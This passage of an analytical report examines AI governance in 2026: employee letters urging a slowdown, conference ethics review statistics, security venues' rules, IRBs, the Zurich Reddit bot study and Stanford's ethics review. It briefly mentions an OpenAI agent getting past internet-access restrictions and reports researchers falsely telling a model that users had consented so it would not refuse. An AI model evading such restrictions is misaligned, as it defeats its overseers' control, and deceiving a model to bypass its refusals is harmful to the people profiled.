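| Signatories | Companies and other organisations | Employees of AI companies |
| Main request | No premature restrictions on open models | Government support for tools to slow AI development if necessary |
| First count | 25 | 1,134 |
| Later count | More than 270 by 3 August | 1,324 by 2 August |
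| Notable absence | Anthropic | xAI |
| Anonymous signatories | None | 267 of the first 1,134 |

Most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, used LinkedIn staff counts to estimate that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because the list of signatories includes people from other parts of Google. The percentages don't measure opposition, since many of the rest may never have seen the statement or may have avoided signing anything. Senior people signed in larger proportions, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders.

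OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). But on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the *New York Times* that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

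### Anonymous signatures and public doubts

Nearly a quarter of the 2026 letter's first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Anonymity was more common in a 2024 letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent staff from criticising them. Six of its 13 signatories withheld their names, The Hill reported. Many of the 2026 signatories were agreeing with their employers, so they probably had less to fear than the 2024 signatories, who were accusing theirs.

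Anyone can ask a named signatory whether the signature is real, but outsiders have to trust the organisers about the 267 anonymous ones. The organisers did know the identity of at least one pseudonymous signatory. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name, but that they had decided it would be cooler to list him as roon.

Anonymous signatures also do less to build trust between companies. If Google's managers learn that an unnamed person at Meta is worried, they can't tell whether that person has any influence there. But a list that accepted only real names would leave out people who feared their managers' reaction, and would make agreement look strongest in the companies whose leaders already approved.

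John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might have to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, a worried engineer at Google may suppose that engineers at OpenAI are content to race. This matters because, on Bicchieri's account of norms, people follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it.

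The 70 comments on that day's list also reveal how far the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to control the pace of AI development could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". The disagreement was just as wide inside Anthropic:

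- Jeremy Hadfield did not believe that the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal".
- Grace Atwood wrote that slowing down did not mean reducing the pace of research and development.

In 2023, Struckman and Kupiec had to send 143 emails to discover this kind of disagreement. Readers can see it immediately when comments are published beside the signatures, but only 6% of signatories left a comment, and they may not be typical.

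### What the letter caused and what the incidents caused

OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026, the month *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, but the letter was probably not the cause. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and Axios reports that he said so before a podcast interview that Gold dates to 28 July, the day the letter appeared. OpenAI's leaders may have known the letter was coming, since some of them signed it, but the breach is enough to explain the pause.

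In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause, after one of its agents had got past restrictions on internet access. Both pauses followed security failures that the company had to deal with regardless of any letter. A company that slowed down without an incident of its own would be better evidence of a letter's influence.

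The breach probably also helped the letter. It had made the danger concrete a week before publication, and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" when he signed. But Anthropic had already proposed the letter's main idea, a verifiable way to pause AI development, in June, so the breach probably affected the number of signatures more than the content.

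The letter's clearest effect was on how people talked. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety called for initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development". They addressed this to the companies and asked them to agree a framework for it immediately. The employees had asked a government to build the tools, and these politicians asked the employers to get on with it. (Schulman had said in July that he wanted the companies to start before the government did.)

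On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called for companies to slow the rollout of increasingly powerful AI. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that other company leaders backed the call. Amodei had signed the letter, so it can't have persuaded him, but it may have given him cover of the kind Reiner described in 2023, because he could now point to hundreds of employees at rival companies who shared his worry. By then, however, the summer's incidents had given him a stronger argument for slowing down.

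### Lobbying, delay and distraction

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to *Pacing the Frontier* by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." Experts Nolan interviewed replied that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. That reply is overstated, since OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without an international agreement, though stopping for a year would be much harder. Sinofsky's criticism therefore applies fairly to any executive who treats the lack of an agreement as a reason to do nothing, but most of the signatories were employees who couldn't stop their companies by themselves.

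The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signatories had partly conceded this point by asking for an international effort. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer, commented that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety, while Dylan Moore of OpenAI insisted that the United States should keep its lead. Both could sign because the statement did not say what would happen if China refused.

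Other critics regard such letters as lobbying by large companies that want rules to keep out smaller ones. The Next Web calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". The charge is hard to test against *Pacing the Frontier*, because the mechanism doesn't exist yet and nobody knows whom it would burden. A slowdown at the frontier would restrict the largest laboratories first, but they could afford the paperwork more easily than a start-up could. The open-weights letter is a clearer case of lobbying, since companies signed it together to influence a pending decision that affected their sales.

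An older complaint is that these letters distract people from harms that already exist. When the extinction statement appeared, the linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harm companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". Many of the pause letter's early signatories would have partly agreed. They talked to Struckman and Kupiec about misinformation, phishing and lost jobs, and Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger". The complaint fits the letter's wording better than it fits their views, but newspapers quote the wording, so a signatory who cares mostly about phishing may end up publicising a fear of extinction.

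Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the opposite complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, that it played down the danger. He pointed to the phrase "address emerging risks", which one reader could take to mean better computer security and another the survival of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it because fewer people would have signed a plainer text. As with the extinction statement, a short, vague text attracts many people who mean different things by it, and they may disagree when somebody proposes an actual rule.

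### Neither letter sets a rule for release

The two letters of July 2026 give researchers little guidance on whether to publish a model's weights. The organisations behind the first opposed premature restrictions but did not say what would make a restriction timely. The employees behind the second wrote about the pace of development and mentioned model releases only as something that others were already working to monitor.

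OpenAI supported both letters, which The Next Web described as "opposite instincts". Combining the two would be difficult in practice, because if a very capable model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can keep improving it while the leading laboratories wait. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned, however, that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems into private use, where nobody independent could examine them.

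Neither letter sets a rule on releasing models, so as release norms both fail the first of the five tests of enforceability. Without a rule, nobody can detect, judge or punish a breach. Moonshot AI could have signed both letters and released Kimi K3 without breaching either.

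## Ethics review at machine learning conferences

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are among the best-known machine learning conferences. Unlike the people who signed the letters of July 2026, their organisers have written rules about risky research and can refuse researchers a publication they badly want. Since 2020 they have also sent papers that raise ethical concerns to specialists for *ethics review*. But they only see a project near its end, when the researchers have built the model and may already have put it online.

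### From the checklist to the decision

NeurIPS (2026) describes its current procedure in the *Main Track Handbook*.

1. *Checklist.* Authors answer questions about reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. The organisers reject any paper that arrives without the checklist, according to the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, but they tell reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject.
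2. *Flag.* The technical reviewers, who judge the science, can mark a paper with an *ethics flag*. The form lists eight kinds of major concern, including privacy, discrimination, and safety and security. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, can also flag one.
3. *Ethics review.* Ethics reviewers comment on the flagged paper, and the authors can reply. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to take up to five papers each.
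4. *Decision.* Ethics reviewers can only advise. The programme chairs, who run the whole process, may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. They have also accepted papers on condition that the authors make particular changes.

A reviewer who is already sure that a paper has a problem can skip the third step and tell the area chair. One example in the handbook is a paper that ignores the harmful uses of its method. The area chair may ask for a revision or reject the paper "with encouragement to submit to another conference".

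Technical reviewers can also give the lowest score to a paper with unaddressed ethical problems. A conference can therefore reject a paper partly on ethical grounds without recording it as an ethical rejection, so official counts of such rejections are probably too low.

### Six years of flags

In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors for a section on the broader impact of their work and added a separate track for papers that raised ethical concerns (NeurIPS, 2021). Chairs could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021, when NeurIPS also published its first ethics guidelines and introduced the checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). That year's checklist suggested gated release of models as one way to reduce harm.

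*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, which all eight met. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors couldn't make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. In a separate track for datasets, ten papers were flagged and one was rejected partly on ethical grounds.

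The results were similar that year at NAACL, a language-processing conference. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that about 150 papers were flagged. Seven were conditionally accepted, and six of those were accepted in the end.

The number of flagged papers has grown since. NeurIPS (2023) reported 474 in 2022 and 502 in 2023, although the share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. Bengio and colleagues, as organisers, called the 2021 reviews "educational, not prohibitive", and the 2026 call for volunteers still describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". When NeurIPS rejected papers for gross violations, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

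### Reviewers seldom flag the same paper

As an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, with only three papers in common. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about 13% of the time. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about half a paper on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the flags carry some information, but whether a paper gets one depends heavily on who reviews it.

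Ethics reviewers disagreed as well. When two of them examined the same flagged paper, both said it had no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, only one did in about 26%, and neither did in the remaining 39%.

Some technical reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the chairs found these papers late in the process by searching for keywords. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, but reviewers' habit of flagging papers they disliked may explain part of the gap.

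### What the rules require when authors release a model

Under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model". The example in the rules is requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access.

This is more specific than anything the GPT-4chan signatories could point to in 2022, but it leaves authors to decide what counts as a high risk. The safeguard in the example is also weak. Hugging Face built a gate for GPT-4chan and concluded almost at once that it was not enough. Under the next item in the same code, authors who release their work should include what others need to examine it, such as code and weights. Authors can therefore cite the code to justify either uploading everything or restricting access.

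ICLR has no specific rule on releasing models. In its *Code of Ethics*, last reviewed in August 2020, ICLR asks researchers to minimise harm but adds that the code "should not be seen as prescriptive". The author guidelines it issued in 2026 for its next conference require authors to acknowledge the code, but an ethics statement is optional. In 2024, ICML referred readers to the NeurIPS guidelines for a fuller account of ICML's own flag categories. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences, also suggests gated release as one of several possible precautions.

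### What authors change before they resubmit

Most flagged papers don't appear at the conference that flagged them. A flag could still help if the authors fixed the problem before submitting the paper elsewhere. In September 2026, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues published *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, a study of whether authors do this.

The study uses ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. It identified 2,498 flagged submissions among 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. There were 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, and 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

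Nishi and colleagues then searched a database of publications for later versions, allowing for new titles and co-authors. They ranked 6,618 candidates, kept the 601 best matches and read each pair, which left 446 genuine resubmissions. For each one they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
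|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors either did not address the concern or mostly revised the text, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In the other 17%, they changed the research. Some removed identifying information, some added safety tests, and some sought approval from an institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on human subjects. The "Procedures" category includes decisions about release, so at most 71 of the 446 groups (16%) changed how they released something. The true figure is probably much lower, because the category also covers consent, access and oversight.

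Some of the 83% who didn't change their research may have had no real problem to fix. If ICLR's flags were as unreliable as those at NeurIPS in 2021, about 35% of them concerned papers that two specialists would have cleared. Excluding those papers, and assuming that no author made changes in response to a baseless flag, the share who changed their research rises from 17% to about 26%, which is still a minority.

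On the other hand, the 17% may be too high an estimate of the flags' effect. Authors often improve their methods between conferences, and Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged papers. Four researchers assigned the categories and met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

They also could not identify projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. They found no later version of 1,411 papers. If authors abandoned one in ten of these for ethical reasons, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 in which authors changed their research. But ethical concerns probably don't explain most of the 1,411. Reviewers reject many papers for technical reasons, and 44% of all flags came from the 2026 conference, whose authors had had only months to publish again.

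The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Their authors had the most reason to do what reviewers asked, as the eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS suggest.

### Why promises disappear

Nishi and colleagues think that authors stop cooperating after a rejection because the reviewers no longer have any say over the paper. During the discussion period, a reviewer can still raise the paper's score, so authors have a reason to promise changes. Reviewers at the next conference may never learn about the problem.

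The condition that governed the petitions, C < p × L, applies here too. C is now the time needed to fix the problem, L is the time lost to another rejection, and p is the chance that reviewers will reject the paper over the problem. Suppose a fix takes four weeks and another rejection would waste twelve. If p is 50%, the expected loss from doing nothing is six weeks, so the fix is worth making. If new reviewers have only a 13% chance of even noticing the problem, as the NeurIPS experiment suggests, the expected loss is at most about a week and a half, and a self-interested author will leave the problem alone.

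To see whether authors behaved like this, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. They chose eleven where the research seemed to have changed, six where the authors already followed the practice in question, and eight with no apparent change. Authors often replied at length to ethical criticism and made partial concessions that were missing from the later version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. That reviewer wasn't always hostile, and in at least one case scored the paper higher than the other reviewers did.

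These histories fit the leverage explanation, but some authors thought the criticism was wrong, and several treated it as a dispute about the conventions of different disciplines. Comparing these cases with flagged papers that ICLR accepted would test the explanation better, because those authors made their promises to reviewers who could still hold them to account.

Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". The third accepted several criticisms as "fair points" and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, but considered the main objection a matter of presentation. Three people can't represent the field, but the third interview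 shows that reviewers can get authors to do a lot of extra work without convincing them that the research was flawed.

The remark about a coin flip is only a moderate exaggeration. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed the same NeurIPS experiment and found that the two committees made different acceptance decisions on 23% of the papers. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again.

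### Making a flag follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would state the type of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the resubmission. The technical reviewers and area chairs would not learn the earlier scores or the name of the previous conference, and the new conference would not have to accept the earlier verdict.

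This would solve the leverage problem more directly than better training for reviewers, because someone would certainly look at the concern again. But it would reverse a deliberate policy. The NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, since doing so could reveal who wrote the paper. A fresh start also protects authors from a careless or unfair reviewer, and that protection is worth keeping because so many flags are doubtful.

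The confidential channel would preserve much of it. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors disclose conflicts of interest that only the programme chairs and an integrity chair can see, and the chairs may pass on limited details if they matter. A conference could handle earlier ethics flags the same way.

Getting authors to answer honestly is harder, because those who conceal an earlier flag avoid the extra scrutiny. Organisers could check the answers against ICLR's public record, but for papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML the conferences would have to share private files. They would also need more ethics reviewers. If each paper received two reviews and each volunteer handled five papers, the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR in 2026 would require 440 reviewers, and NeurIPS recruited 105 in 2021. The real number would be smaller because only resubmitted papers would need the additional check,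 but ethics reviewers are already scarce.

The proposal is worth trying, starting with ICLR papers. It would help most with faults that authors can still correct, such as careless handling of personal data. Nishi and colleagues also suggest a short ethics submission before authors collect data and run experiments. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) likewise objects that conferences enforce their requirements only at the end of research, and proposes review before funding.

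### Stricter paperwork in computer security

Computer security conferences now make firmer demands of authors. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 ethics rules of six such conferences. In the table, "partly" means that the conference encourages something or requires it only in some circumstances.

| Requirement | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
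|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Analysis of who is affected | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Steps to reduce harm | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Discussion of misuse | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Report of ethics board review | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
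| Telling makers about flaws found | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Power to reject for non-compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

USENIX Security has the most demanding ethics requirements. It requires authors to describe how they reduced each harm or list the risks they left in place, and to explain why they went ahead. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS can also reject a paper over ethics, but they explain their requirements in one or two sentences.

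Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI systems able to attack computer networks on their own. Security testers can use such a system to check a company's defences with its permission, but it is equally useful to criminals. In 31 of the papers (57%), the authors acknowledged that people could misuse their system, but only eight papers (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to this kind of attacker.

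In 49 papers, the authors described how they had protected their own experiment, for instance by running it in an isolated environment. These measures don't protect the public once other people have the system. Authors published the code or the key instructions in half the papers, and said in only four that they had withheld the code or limited access for security reasons.

Papers that mentioned misuse were more likely than the others to come with code or instructions (19 of 31, or 61%, compared with 8 of 23, or 35%). Perhaps people who publish a tool feel they ought to add a warning.

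The audit doesn't test the 2026 rules, because most of the papers are older and many appeared at other conferences or only as preprints. It also measures what authors reported, and some may have taken precautions without mentioning them. But Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much, since authors can satisfy most of them by writing about risks. The ICLR resubmissions support this view, because authors there changed their wording twice as often as they changed their research. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly about the terms of release and advice for defenders.

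### Weights that arrive before the reviewers

NeurIPS and ICLR both let authors post a preprint, a public version of a paper that has not yet passed review. Authors often do, and may upload the model's weights with it. ICLR's latest paper deadline was 16 September 2026, and decisions are due on 9 December. Anyone who uploaded weights on deadline day gave the public twelve weeks to copy them before the chairs could reject the paper.

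Anonymity makes it hard for reviewers even to learn that this has happened. NeurIPS forbids them to search for a paper's authors, and a search for the model would probably reveal who they are. ICLR also keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions public on its reviewing site, and authors can't delete them. If a paper explained how to build something dangerous, the explanation would stay public even after ICLR rejected the paper.

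Review can still affect releases that authors have put off until acceptance. In 2021, some NeurIPS ethics reviewers recommended limiting the distribution of data or code, and a conditional acceptance can make such a recommendation a requirement.

### Conference review and the five tests

NeurIPS has a stated rule on risky models, but it sets no threshold. Detection of violations is poor because it depends on busy reviewers, who rarely agree on which papers to flag and can't easily look for the model weights. OpenAI and the GPT-4chan signatories couldn't settle who may judge a release, but this is the easiest question for a conference because authors submit their work to the programme chairs and expect them to rule on it.

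Rejection hurts a doctoral student who needs publications, but the harm is limited because another conference will have a deadline within months. The NeurIPS handbook also allows heavier penalties for ethical violations. The organisers may withdraw a published paper, tell the authors' employers or share the authors' names with other conferences. The stand-alone NeurIPS *Code of Ethics* mentions only rejection. The handbook's longer list refers to "colluding parties", so it seems to have been copied from the rule against authors who conspire with reviewers and may not have been written with model releases in mind.

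*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics statements work mainly as signals of good reputation, and that institutions need a veto over how others use or distribute research, rather than power over publication. The paper's mathematical model can't show that a veto would work, because it assumes perfect enforcement wherever a veto exists. But the paper is right that conferences lack such a veto. Chairs can keep a paper out of the programme, but they have no means of removing a file from someone else's server.

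Ethics review applies only to people who want to publish at a conference. That includes most academics and many company researchers, but a company can announce a model on its own website, and a hobbyist may not need a publication. After Yannic Kilcher's team dropped its planned paper on GPT-4chan, no conference had any power over him.

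## University ethics boards and the proposed review board for model release

University ethics boards deal with researchers much earlier than conferences do. In the United States, researchers who study human subjects generally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before they collect data or pay participants. But IRBs protect study participants, and people harmed by a released model were usually not part of any study. Three responses to this gap are a review tied to grant money, a proposed board for model release, and a proposed veto over how others use research.

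### What an IRB can stop

The American system grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis for 40 years without telling them their diagnosis. The Service offered them no treatment, even after penicillin became available. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out ethical principles in response, and federal regulations known as the Common Rule turned them into requirements.

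An institutional review board (IRB) can approve a project, refuse it or demand changes, according to *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences. Researchers show the board their procedures and the materials participants will see, and they must return to it if the design changes. IRBs rarely refuse a project outright, but universities have a strong reason to take them seriously. According to Sahoo and colleagues, an institution without a working IRB loses its eligibility for federal research money, and starting a study without approval can bring sanctions on both the institution and the researcher.

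Most model releases never reach an institutional review board (IRB), because the Common Rule covers research about people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that IRBs such as Stanford's consider the study of an algorithm outside their remit. A team that trains a model on public data and uploads the weights may never have to contact the board.

Even when a study has participants, the Common Rule limits what the board may consider. Under Section 46.111, IRBs should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they review. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, boards generally take this to mean that they should not consider risks to society.

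The wording is arguably narrower than that. If someone commits fraud with downloaded weights a week after their release, the effect is hardly long-range, and a file of weights is more like a tool than a piece of knowledge. But this argument would help only in studies that had human subjects. Microsoft Research's ethics programme has gone further by reading "human subjects" broadly enough to include effects on communities and societies.

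The restriction also has a reasonable purpose. Almost any research could eventually contribute to some harm, so a board allowed to consider every distant consequence could block almost any study.

Still, *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (*Science*, 2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that only the United States forbids ethics committees to consider research's effects on society. Eight countries require it, and thirteen permit it. The survey covered biomedical research, so it doesn't show that committees in the other 21 countries examine language models.

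Americans have discussed changing the rule. At a 2021 workshop, summarised in *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*, OHRP, the federal office responsible for protecting research subjects, asked whether IRBs should review risks to people outside a study. *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (2025) argues that parts of the Common Rule should be reconsidered because research using genomic data or AI can harm whole groups. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) share the concern about groups but disagree with proposals to solve the problem through large changes to IRBs. Several of them help run the alternative at Stanford.

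### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run dozens of AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Some of the accounts posed as rape survivors, or as Black people opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate AI model guessed users' age, race, location and politics from their posting histories so that the bots could tailor their arguments.

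According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences looked at the study beforehand and called it "exceptionally challenging". It recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the university said these recommendations were "not legally binding" and that the researchers were responsible for their own work.

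The researchers ran the experiment without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, said it violated the company's user agreement and the forum's own rules. If he was right, a binding version of the third recommendation would have prevented the experiment in that form. The recommendation to inform participants was easier to dispute, since researchers could claim that users who knew about the bots would respond differently.

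The instructions to the profiling model are harder to defend. The researchers falsely told it that users had "provided informed consent" and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Presumably they wrote this to stop the model from refusing, which suggests they knew consent was an issue.

The consequences came from several directions:

- Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers.
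- The university announced an investigation, including a review of how it had assessed the project. The ethics committee planned stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments on them.
- The researchers decided not to publish their results. The university said they did so "on their own accord", though by then they faced a public outcry and a legal threat.
- The forum's moderators withheld the researchers' names for privacy reasons, as did the university.

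Banning the accounts had little effect on the researchers, because they had already finished the experiment. Giving up a publication probably hurt them more, though some of the work was already public because they had circulated an anonymous draft. Their anonymity also protected them from the informal penalties that community norms depend on, such as being shunned by colleagues.

The case closely resembles GPT-4chan, except that no ethics board had any authority over Yannic Kilcher.

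| | Zurich | GPT-4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the bots | University researchers whose names stayed private | Kilcher, under his own name |
| Review beforehand | A faculty committee, which could only advise | None |
| Whether anyone told the users | No | No |
| How the bots behaved | Argued with individuals, sometimes under invented identities | Imitated the forum's own posters |
| Response of the forum's owner | Banned the accounts and threatened legal action | Eventually blocked Kilcher |
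| Response of other institutions | An investigation by the university | A block on downloads by Hugging Face |
| Response of other researchers | No named person to censure | A public statement with 360 signatories |
| What became public | An anonymous draft | The weights, the data and a video |

The committee made little difference to what happened on the forum, but its advice later gave everybody a standard for judging the Zurich researchers, who had been told in advance what they ought to do. Kilcher's critics, by contrast, had to argue about whether he had broken any rule at all.

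Both disputes over the bots were about deployment. If the Zurich team had built the same persuasive system and uploaded it without testing it on anyone, there would have been no participants to inform and no forum rules to break. Two of the committee's three recommendations would not have applied, even though anyone else could then have run the experiment.

### Grant money as leverage at Stanford

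In 2020 a group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to examine the risks that institutional review boards (IRBs) leave out. Most AI researchers there don't need IRB approval, but they often need funding, so the group arranged for the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) to withhold grants until researchers had completed the review.

1. Applicants attach a statement, usually about a page long, to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explain how their research design will reduce them.
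2. HAI judges the proposals on their merits and sends ESR only those it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. Some projects pass with comments. The panel asks the others to respond, and may go through several rounds with them.
5. ESR makes a recommendation, and HAI decides whether to pay.

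The panel had to change the instructions early on because researchers were naming risks and then arguing that those risks were unlikely. It began asking for a principle that anyone in the field should follow and a specific way to apply it in the project. For example, one team building AI tutors promised to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

Other promises were weaker. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. After several exchanges, the team committed to explaining the privacy features of its design in every paper it published. In the study of flagged conference papers, this would have counted as a change of wording.

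### What the review changed

In its first year, ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked 16 of the teams to respond to its comments, including all six that applied for large grants. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers and received replies from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. The paper's percentages are consistent with 15 of 26 respondents saying yes. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%.

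Interviews help clarify what "influenced" meant. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four named a specific change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team considered reorganising its whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their work to point to a change but expected the review to affect it. Five said the review had changed nothing, and one had already collected the data the panel was asking about.

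These results probably make the review look somewhat better than it was. A few people had applied to the programme partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, and the researchers who designed ESR also wrote the evaluation, although outsiders conducted the interviews. The evaluation had no comparison group, and nobody had measured the applicants' attitudes beforehand. Still, the requirement evidently reached people who would not have volunteered, since 37% of the researchers whose projects passed without a further round said they would take part again only if they had to.

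The panel supported every proposal, which could mean that it was good at improving projects or that it found it hard to say no. At least one panellist wanted to veto several proposals. Most researchers in the survey thought ESR should be able to reject especially problematic proposals, but some interviewees, mostly engineers, were reluctant to give it that power. One medical researcher pointed out that an IRB gets into serious trouble if it approves too many harmful experiments, and doubted that ESR should have much authority without facing similar consequences.

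Stanford HAI (2024) describes the most relevant case for model release in a letter to the National Science Foundation, a large public funder. Researchers wanted to build a model that would predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that someone could use the model to find poisons, so they promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The ESR panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to ESR for help. ESR then began developing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

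The review worked well there because it made researchers look for a danger while they could still change the project. But the panel had no rule to give them, so even after doing what it asked, they didn't know which safeguards would be enough.

### The limits of a grant condition

By November 2024 ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in funding. It had found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of HAI projects. The scheme is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which has a deadline of 18 August 2026, requires a one-page ESR statement and lists the review's recommendation among the selection criteria.

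HAI has kept the final decision throughout. Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, says that if a team and the panel can't agree, HAI's leadership will decide. It also describes ESR as "a coach, not a reviewer". That role probably makes researchers more candid about risks, but it leaves ESR poorly placed to stop a determined team from releasing something.

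The timing is also a problem. ESR reviews a project before the money arrives, usually before the model exists, and researchers decide much later whether to upload the weights. In 2021 the organisers were arranging to review projects again through researchers' annual reports to the funder. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications thirty days after the project ends. Teams are not specifically required to report whether they kept their ethical commitments, and the weights may have been online for months by the time the report is due.

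HAI expects to award about 25 seed grants of up to $75,000 each in 2026. These are small sums compared with the cost of building a leading model. A grant can pay for fine-tuning an open-weight model, which is enough to create some of the risks in this field, but a company training a frontier model doesn't need one.

### The proposed board for model release

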